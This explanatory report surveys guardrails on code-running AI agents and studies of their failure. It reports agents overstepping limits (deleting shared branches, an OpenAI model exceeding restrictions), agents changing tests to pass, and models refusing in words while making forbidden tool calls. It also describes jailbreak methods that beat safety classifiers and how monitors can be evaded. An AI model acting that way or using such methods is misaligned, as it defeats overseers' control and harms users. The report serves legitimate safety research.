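# Guardrails on AI systems that can write and run code, and why they fail

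## What guardrails do, and what changes when a model can run code

Guardrails are technical measures that developers use to stop an AI system from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. The systems in this report run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to write new text, including code. A guardrail can be trained into the model, as a tendency to decline some requests, or built into the software that checks the model's text, carries out its commands and isolates the machine they run on.

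At first, guardrails dealt almost entirely with text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chat window. The model declined some requests, and when it failed to refuse, the user got text they should not have had. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let the model call outside services, and a code interpreter, which ran programs the model wrote. Coding agents such as Cognition's Devin arrived in 2024 and spread the following year. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, as The Decoder reports, and OpenAI's Codex followed that spring.

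In this report, an agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, receives the results and picks the next step. There is no agreed definition, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls and applies rules to them. A tool call is a structured request from the model asking the harness to take an action, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page.

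### Five layers between a request and its effects

Suppose a programmer opens a coding agent in a folder and types "tidy this project and run the tests". The tests are small programs that check whether the software still works. Even a request this innocent goes through five layers of guardrails.

The request first meets the model's own training. Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline certain requests. The model sees more than any other layer because it reads the user's message, the conversation so far and every file that enters it later. It can stop any output, including a tool call, by not writing it. But training only makes a model tend to refuse. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer on the subject, notes that safety training may not cover every way of framing a request, and that a prompt that fails once may succeed when the user alters or repeats it. A jailbreak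 is a user input that gets a model to do something its guardrails should prevent. The request to tidy a project doesn't need one, so the model writes a short plan and a tool call to list the files.

Classifiers add a separate check on the same exchange. A classifier is a separate model, or a component that reads the main model's internal states, and it labels text or actions as allowed or not. It can hold back a message before the model answers, or cut off the answer. Kumari mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which examine prompts and responses, and a type OpenAI is developing that monitors the model's internal signals as it writes and can also block tool calls. A user who persuades the model to comply still has to get past the classifiers. But classifiers mostly check for forbidden subject matter, which a request to tidy a folder doesn't contain.

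A tool call is only text until the harness runs it on a computer, and the harness's permission rules determine which calls go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such set of rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without further checks. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers keep a record of changes there and can review them. Everything else goes to a classifier, including web fetches, edits elsewhere and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and withholds tool results because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. In the example, the agent reads and edits the source files without these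 checks. The command that starts the tests goes to the classifier, which also has the user's request and approves the command.

Claude Code used to ask the user such questions by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have sent them to the classifier instead, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of the prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose in a dummy environment than on their own machines, so the true gap may well be smaller. But the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to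 about 5% after fifty prompts, which looks a lot like fatigue. Approval also requires a person who can understand the command. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex had 137 times as many individual users who were not developers in early June 2026 as in August 2025.

The harness then starts the tests, turning the model's text into action. The permission check covered one line, but that line may start hundreds of small programs, some of which will start others. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, once control passes to a subprocess (a program started by another program), the harness can't observe or control it.

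The sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks running code can reach, still applies. The operating system enforces these limits on every process inside, whatever started it. NVIDIA treats two limits on files as mandatory: no writing outside the working folder, and no changes to the agent's own configuration files, since these can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox. If one of the project's tests tries to save something in the programmer's home directory, the write fails. The limits don't take the purpose of an action into account, so a sandbox would stop a harmless note in the wrong folder but permit the deletion of every file in the right one. Many common sandboxes also share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine around them, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine. NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine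 where possible. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Tests often need the network to download a library or query a database. The fifth layer limits egress (the traffic that leaves a sandbox and the routes it can take) and credentials, the passwords and keys that determine what the agent may do on the systems it reaches. Egress rules restrict destinations, so the agent might be allowed to connect to the library's download site but not to an unknown server. Credentials should follow least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. NVIDIA advises starting with no credentials and adding them task by task, ideally short-lived ones. In this case, the agent would get a key to the test database but not to the live customer database. These limits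 reduce the damage when all the earlier layers have failed, but they don't check what the agent sends over a permitted connection. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over such a connection without ever leaving its sandbox.

The tests finish. Two have failed, and the error messages go back to the model as text, which starts the loop again.

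### What running code changes

When a chatbot writes something dangerous, a person still has to read it, believe it and act on it, but an agent's tool call can do harm without that person. Yang notes that a developer can discard a bad sentence and have the model generate another, but generating again does not restore a deleted file or make a leaked key secret. It is uncertain how often agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and found signs of at least one safeguard behind 80% of the calls. Anthropic's own model made these judgments, without access to what customers' software did with the calls. Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls.

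A command's effects also depend on circumstances that its text does not contain. What looks like the same command may upload code to the team's private store, which is routine, or to a public one, which is a leak. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two, so Anthropic has its classifier check where an upload will go before it runs.

Code is also harder to filter than text because a program can do the same forbidden thing in many ways. A reworded sentence must still convey its meaning to a reader, which gives a filter something to detect, but a program only has to work. Yang observes that rules that match text patterns miss disguised commands, and NVIDIA observes that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. Permission to run any program in a general-purpose language such as Python is permission to do nearly everything the computer can do. In June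 2026, by Anthropic's count, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed whole programming languages, with much the same effect. The company's automatic mode ignores such rules because the most powerful commands would otherwise skip the check.

An agent works in a loop, so it can read an error message and try something else. This makes it useful, but it also lets the agent keep trying after a guardrail blocks an action, because the block comes back as a message with a reason attached. Anthropic instructs its agent to look for a safer path after a block and not to work around it, and stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. A limit is needed because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through. On 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions,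 the classifier let 17% through, mostly because it took a vague remark by the user for consent. If three successive attempts each had that chance independently, at least one would pass in 43% of cases (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic reports that an agent usually finds a harmless alternative after a mistaken block, which would make the figure too high for ordinary work. The figure could be too low for an agent that sticks to its aim, because it can use each denial to choose its next attempt.

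Finally, the work takes many steps, and most guardrails check them one at a time. Reading a file, converting it and sending it somewhere can each be routine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that checks on single actions are no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps can end in an outcome that nobody would have approved. People are also less involved when the work is more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

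How long agents now work unattended varies widely. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds at the start of 2026. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and then shortened a little. Those figures date from before the change of default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that agents run nine times as long between interruptions as they did under the old default. It also quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, one agent ran for about 25 hours without a break. By July 2026, OpenAI was writing about models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even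 weeks". Many agents also run side by side. OpenAI reports that the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users inside the company regularly get through more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

These numbers measure how long an agent runs. They are easy to confuse with the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes, which measure how long a task would take a skilled person. An agent may also have needed human help during a long run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks from the company's own researchers that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in roughly the first seven months of 2026 involved at least one human intervention.

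### Three sources of failure

It makes a great difference who, or what, is pushing against a guardrail.

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who wants a forbidden result and tries to jailbreak the model. Only refusal training and the developer's classifiers help much here, because users on their own computers write the permission rules, supply the credentials and can switch off the sandbox. A user who wants to produce malware will also approve every permission prompt.

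In other cases the user is the victim. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or other material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. The project in the example might include a stranger's file containing an instruction meant to escape human notice. Permission rules, sandboxes and network limits are especially useful here because they protect the user from an agent that someone else is controlling. Anthropic also scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to suspicious results before the agent reads them.

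The remaining source is the model itself, which can overstep while doing a task it was right to accept. One of Anthropic's own users asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work within a project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without establishing whose it was. A jailbreak classifier would not flag either request, and no outsider was involved. Anthropic distinguishes this overeagerness from honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, and both from a model pursuing a goal of its own, which it said it had not seen in practice. The distinction matters a good deal for training the model but hardly matters for a guardrail that judges actions,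 since the guardrail has to block the deletion in every case.

Overstepping grows more serious as models become more persistent. OpenAI reports that in 2026 it suspended internal access to one long-running model because the model had gone past its restrictions to finish assigned work, and that it restored limited access only after adding a monitor that follows each session from start to finish. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models while it strengthened the environments they run in.

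## Requests refused in chat and fulfilled in code

A language model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse, so it continues a request for malware much as it continues a request for a recipe. Refusal training comes afterwards, usually in two stages. First, developers collect requests, have people or other models write good replies, and train the model to reproduce those replies. The good reply to a harmful request is a refusal, perhaps with an offer of something safer.

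The second stage is preference training. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater, either a person or another model working from written principles, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. In the standard method, if reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). If A scores two points higher than B, that probability is about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model until its replies score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

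In both stages, developers correct the model on the requests they have collected and rely on it to generalise to others, rather than giving it a rule such as "never produce malware". It often does generalise, and refuses requests in wordings the developers didn't anticipate. But *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) points out that developers train and test safety overwhelmingly on text. The model mostly learns how to answer a person who asks for something harmful, and gets far less practice at refusing to fill in a harmful line in a data file or make a harmful tool call.

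### The Copilot study

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether GitHub Copilot, a coding agent built into a programmer's editor, would fulfill requests in code that it refused in chat. By their account, Guo and colleagues' *RedCode* (2024) had already found that agents accepted a risky operation more readily when it was written as code than when it was described in a sentence. But that study was several generations of models old, and nobody had tested a whole programming project in a commercial product.

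Copilot lets the user choose the model behind it. Kumar and Maple tested two of Anthropic's models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two of Google's (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 204 harmful requests from three public collections. Of these, 78 came from Hammurabi's Code, which covers harmful programming such as malware, and the rest came from HarmBench and AdvBench, which cover a wider range of harms. They tested each of the 816 model-request pairs under four conditions.

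Three conditions were baselines. In the first, the request was typed directly into the chat window. In the second, the agent had to read the request from a data file and answer it. In the third, the agent was asked, in a single step, to repair some code by adding the request and an answer. The fourth condition was the full workflow, a longer programming project that Kumar and Maple presented as a safety test of another model. Here the harmful requests were items of data, and the agent wrote its answers as text in a file while trying to improve a measured result. The person at the keyboard followed a fixed script and never supplied any part of an answer.

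Each of the three baselines produced 8 unsafe answers out of 816, all in reply to requests from Hammurabi's Code. Each model failed equally often in all three, which suggests that a few particular requests caused the failures and that the framing made no difference. The full workflow produced 816 unsafe answers out of 816, with the first appearing after about six exchanges.

### What the comparison can show

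A gap between 1% and 100% is too wide to result from scoring errors. The models, requests, editor and settings were the same throughout, so the baselines show that neither putting a request in a file nor calling it a code repair is enough to get an answer.

Kumar and Maple also conclude that the multi-turn programming workflow caused the failure. That is harder to establish, because the workflow differed from the baselines in several ways at once: it was longer, had a respectable purpose, built up gradually and gave the agent a score to improve. They did not test an equally long conversation with no programming in it. Long conversations weaken refusals on their own. Cisco (2026) tested 15 leading models, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, against 2% to 65% for single messages. Cisco sells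 security products and has an interest in alarming numbers, but the direction of the result is unsurprising. Conversation length may explain some of the Copilot result.

The 816 answers may come from as few as four independent conversations, because each model got one fresh session per condition and the workflow presented the requests in groups. An agent that had already written one group of harmful answers could refer to them when it wrote the next. The complete absence of refusals therefore doesn't support the conclusion that 816 independent trials would, which is that the true refusal rate is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The result shows that all four models complied and then kept complying, but it's a poor guide to how often an agent would comply in the first place.

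It matters little that the unsafe text is in a test file, since the user can open the file. The standard for "unsafe" was fairly strict. An answer counted only if it was specific, actionable and did what the request asked, so partial answers and mere warnings did not count. Two experts applied this standard independently and agreed on every answer. They didn't know which model had written each one, but they appear to have rated only answers from the workflow, so their agreement can't show that they would have caught a weak one. They judged the answers by reading them, and the paper describes no attempt to run the malware or to compare the answers with what a search engine would have found. Some of the requests in Hammurabi's Code concern copyright, where the harm is much less serious. Kumar and Maple withheld the answers, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check them. It is therefore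 safer to say that the model wrote what it had refused to write than that it produced 816 working weapons.

Kumar and Maple tested a fixed script on one version of one product. Their results prove that the failure exists there, but don't show how other agents behave. They didn't look for the shortest route, so fewer than six exchanges might be enough. They ran their sessions between 2 April and 22 June 2026 on hosted models, which the providers can change at any time. They reported the failure to the providers of the agent and the models, but their paper mentions no reply or fix and doesn't show whether the script would still work.

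### Tasks that need harmful data

Wu, Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness by a different route in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (March 2026, since revised). They built 53 programming projects across eight disciplines, each of which a model can finish only by producing content that it would refuse to produce on request. The opening instruction contains nothing harmful, and the agent works out what the project needs by running the program. Wu and colleagues call the failure "internal safety collapse", which overstates the finding, since an adversary still has to prepare the project.

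The main measurements used three of the projects and a standard set of harmful requests. Another model graded each output from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, working as agents, failed in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the project.

They also put the whole project into a single message, with no loop and no tools. Failures then averaged 92% across the four models, compared with 51% for the best of 14 known jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with Kumar and Maple's conclusion, because a single message was enough and working as an agent made Gemini and Grok fail less often. The two studies used different models, requests and graders, so their percentages aren't comparable. But together they suggest that a coherent task matters more than the number of turns. Kumar and Maple's code-repair baseline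 had code and a single step but hardly any task around it.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. They asked for harmful text in three settings: a real test of a safety classifier, which needs such text; an invented task with no working tool behind it; and an unrelated question-answering task with no use for it. GPT-5.2's safeguards failed in 97%, 43% and 23% of cases respectively. DeepSeek-V3.2's failed in 98%, 94% and 73%, so they depended less on whether the task needed the text.

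These results don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues kept a project only if at least one of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had already failed on it, and they state that their figures don't estimate prevalence. It is also unclear whether every one of these outputs is a failure. People who build filters for hate speech need examples of hate speech, and when Wu and colleagues trained an existing filter on their generated text, its score on a public test rose by 30 to 38 points. An agent can't see who is asking or how the file will be used, and what it should do in such a project depends on both.

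They too disclosed their findings to the model providers, but their public record of cases covers 62 models, including later releases such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A recorded case shows only that the failure is still possible, so providers may have made it rarer.

### Refusing in words and acting in tool calls

The harm so far has been text in an unusual place, but an agent can also refuse in words and carry out the action anyway. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed in *AgentHarm* (2024) that agents sometimes refused after already using several tools. Cartagena and Teixeira set out to count such cases in *Mind the GAP* (2026). They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked for things the models should not do, often with a jailbreak attached. Fixed rules, rather than human or model judgment, determined whether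 a tool call was forbidden. They define a gap as a run in which the model makes a forbidden call and refuses in its final message.

Each model ran under three system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Even when the prompt told the model to check that every action was authorised, models refused a request in text but made the forbidden call anyway in 219 of some 4,500 runs, or about 5%. The worst case was GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use, where it made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

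Some of these gaps may be less serious than they look. The tools returned everything they held, so in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. A gap would therefore be recorded even if a model opened a file, saw its contents and rightly declined to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that they can't always distinguish such cases from more serious gaps. But in 76% of the 219 gaps, the model made exactly one forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration.

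The comparison between models needs similar care. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude was safer in that it did less harm, largely because it usually didn't use the tools. It is unclear whether it would stay as cautious in work that requires them.

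Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with five open-weight models and a cleaner measure. They posed each harmful request once in chat and once with tools available, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe call, depending on the model. Refusal in chat was a poor predictor of behavior with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat but acted on 52% of those when it had tools, while Command R 7B refused 67% and acted on 10%. But Command R rarely used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their tool calls were never executed.

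Earlier work had found that refusal in chat depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern whose strength can be measured. Gupta and colleagues also found that this signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and that a weaker signal went with unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its strength in chat stopped only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It stopped 90% in Gemma 3 27B, almost always because the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to control whether a model acts and to have little effect on how safely it acts.

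Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that wording may account for some of the difference between chat and tools in their comparison, because a request that mentions tools can't be worded quite the same as one that doesn't. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports much the same limitation in its own system prompts.

### Three explanations and their remedies

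One explanation is that the training data are too narrow. If developers teach refusal through conversations, a model may not connect it with tool calls and files, which would explain the weaker internal signal. The remedy would be to train on harmful tool calls and file contents as well. But format can't be the full explanation, because the Copilot models did refuse when the request came as a code repair. Models can also already decline tool calls when prompted. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, adding a few sentences about authorisation to the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and every other model improved as well.

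Wu and colleagues favour another explanation, that models comply because they are trained to finish tasks. Developers increasingly train coding models by rewarding results that a program can check, such as a passing test. A model trained this way learns to keep going when something is missing, and to treat a refusal as an unfinished job. Wu and colleagues could read one model's reasoning, and saw it recognise that the content was harmful and write it anyway. They also had to lock the test files in their main experiments, because some agents had changed the tests to pass them. If this explanation is right, training on more examples of polite refusals won't help much, and models would need training tasks in which stopping earns full reward. Kumar and Maple suggest that safety monitors should also watch for users who justify sensitive content by saying it is needed to improve a score.

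The remaining explanation is that the model loses track of the purpose over a long session, because each step looks like routine programming and no single message contains the whole aim. If so, a guardrail should check the whole session and the files it produces. Kumar and Maple recommend both, because a check on chat messages alone would have missed answers that were in a file. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, in which Claude assesses the entire conversation after each of its replies. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, with false alarms in 1%. Filters outside the model can also check whole sessions and files.

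Lost context is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because the harmful requests in the Copilot study were in plain view, in their original wording, rather than divided into pieces that each looked innocent. Cartagena and Teixeira examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning in 254 runs where it made a forbidden call. By a rough keyword count, it had acknowledged the risk in 222 of them. In a separate run, it recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it, but then made the calls anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper. Cartagena and Teixeira were enforcing their rules in that run, and the rules blocked the calls.

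The models in these cases had plenty of context, but they also had a plausible reason to proceed. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 23% as the reason became less plausible, which also suggests that the reason mattered. A monitor that reads the whole session will also read the cover story, so it needs either a way to judge whether the story is true or a rule that prohibits certain content regardless of the story.

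The three explanations may all be partly right, and no experiment so far separates them. Researchers could help separate them by running the Copilot workflow without a score to improve, or by comparing a model before and after the training that rewards finished tasks. Limits outside the model have the advantage of working under any of the three explanations. When Cartagena and Teixeira's rules blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but under the neutral prompt the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

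### What single-prompt tests miss

In direct chat, the four Copilot models avoided unsafe answers to 99% of the requests. A conventional safety test would have covered only these chat answers and passed the models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to improve such tests, based on the company's own experience rather than an experiment. Anthropic supplied two of the four models that failed in Copilot, but that does not make its advice worse.

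Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends testing models by having another model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if any reply is inappropriate. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, built a similar automated attacker and tried it on agents with tools in 176 harmful scenarios. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that some models completed about twice as much harmful work as in single-message tests.

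When one bad reply fails the whole conversation, a model fails longer conversations more often. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply each time fails 2% of one-message tests and 33% of conversations with twenty replies (1 − 0.98²⁰). Scores from such tests mean little without the length of the conversations.

Anthropic also wants developers to count false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses every question about self-harm gets a perfect refusal score but fails the people who most need an answer. Some public measures already account for both kinds of refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis calls it a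 first step. For a coding agent, the next step would be to grade the tool calls and files, because even a longer conversation doesn't show an answer that appears only there.

Human grading is expensive, and Kumar and Maple limited themselves to 204 requests so that people could read every answer. Automated graders are cheaper, but Business Standard notes that they can rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even when it also contains harmful content.

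## Classifiers around the model, and what it costs to break them

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply when a request is presented as part of a plausible task, so some developers add classifiers that check the text separately. These classifiers block some harmless requests and use extra processing power on every reply. Attackers can also defeat them, and researchers have begun to measure how hard that is.

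Much of this work concerns universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most requests of a forbidden kind. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. Getting one answer by luck would be of little use to a novice who can't tell whether it is right.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without a permitted list, the classifiers would block far more harmless questions on the same subject.

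Next, Anthropic uses a language model, which has not had the usual training to refuse, to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic makes more examples from these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary requests look like. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

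Anthropic then uses the examples to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier examines the whole request. It also learns to block requests for an encoded reply, because the output classifier receives only the reply and might not recognise its meaning.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. During training, it is penalized at every token for the gap between its estimate and the complete reply's label. The system stops the reply as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold. If a reply opens with harmless laboratory advice and then turns to purifying a nerve agent, the user sees the opening but little of the rest. A lower threshold stops harmful replies earlier but also cuts off more harmless ones.

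### Testing the 2025 version

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. It invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was caused by a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

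The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a version for chemical weapons that used less compute, and tested it on jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data. The system refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on Claude's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. These tolerable increases were measured on the later version, whereas the 3,000-hour result came from the stricter prototype.

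Red teamers later spent about 3,700 hours over seven days attacking a version of the classifiers, in more than 300,000 conversations. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and that one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

### What changed in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, identifies two weaknesses in the older pair of classifiers. The input classifier could miss a request that an attacker had split up and scattered through harmless material. The output classifier could miss a reply in disguised language because it never saw the request that explained the disguise. Such attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74%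 to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. But the difference between those two scores suggests that a better attack could reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then keeps checking the reply together with the request as the reply is generated. This made scattered and disguised content easier to catch, but it used 50% more compute than the pair. To reduce that, Anthropic put a check that uses less compute in front of the exchange classifier. This first check can be allowed many false alarms because it only passes an exchange on for a closer look.

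The final system uses a linear probe as its low-compute check. While the main model writes, it produces thousands of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It also smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

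If the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In a month-long trial that began in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about 3.5% as much compute as the older pair and about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

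Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk flaw, an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight questions. In the older pair, red-teamers had found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts, and four of those attacks worked on all eight questions.

The evidence for lower running costs is much better than the evidence for greater strength. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts with automated tools found some. The new design explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the older pair refused only 0.073%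 of live traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

### Rare requests and repeated attempts

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

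A developer can tolerate this if a flag only stops one reply. But a flag would be a poor reason to close someone's account, and human reviewers would have to read about 106 flagged requests for each harmful one. A second check helps because it examines a much smaller group of requests, a larger share of which are harmful.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). As with an agent's retries after a block, the true figure depends on how much the attacker learns from each failure. A universal jailbreak changes the calculation more, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it on other requests without searching again.

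Counting flags over time makes retrying much harder. If the service closes an account after five flags, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would need about 200 accounts on average. A harmless user who sends 100 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching five. But false flags aren't spread evenly across users, and a toxicologist or security engineer could collect five in an afternoon.

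Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed what an attacker can do without a limit on retries. Their automated attack needs to know only whether each request was flagged. It produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and it defeated GPT-5's input classifier for about $210 and 800,000 queries. They got past the models' own refusals with simple jailbreaks that people had already found.

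The low prices don't include the months Davies and colleagues spent developing the attack. They also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flags would probably have led to a ban. They attacked the version of Claude's classifiers in use on 27 November 2025, days before the live trial of the newer design began, so the result doesn't show how well that design would resist the attack. UK AISI concludes that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because checks on one exchange at a time are hard to defend against this kind of attack.

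### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for several companies' models under the same conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

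They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tested each attack on eight requests per field and dropped any attack that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 requests, and those that passed that round on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

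Another model graded the answers. FAR.AI's team checked 600 of its grades and found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

FAR.AI calculates cost in two ways. Its headline figure is the money spent attacking a model by random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other figure estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. FAR.AI calculates this by multiplying the price of a query by the number of combinations the attacker has to try and the number of queries needed for each, with a correction for attacks that are nearly the same.

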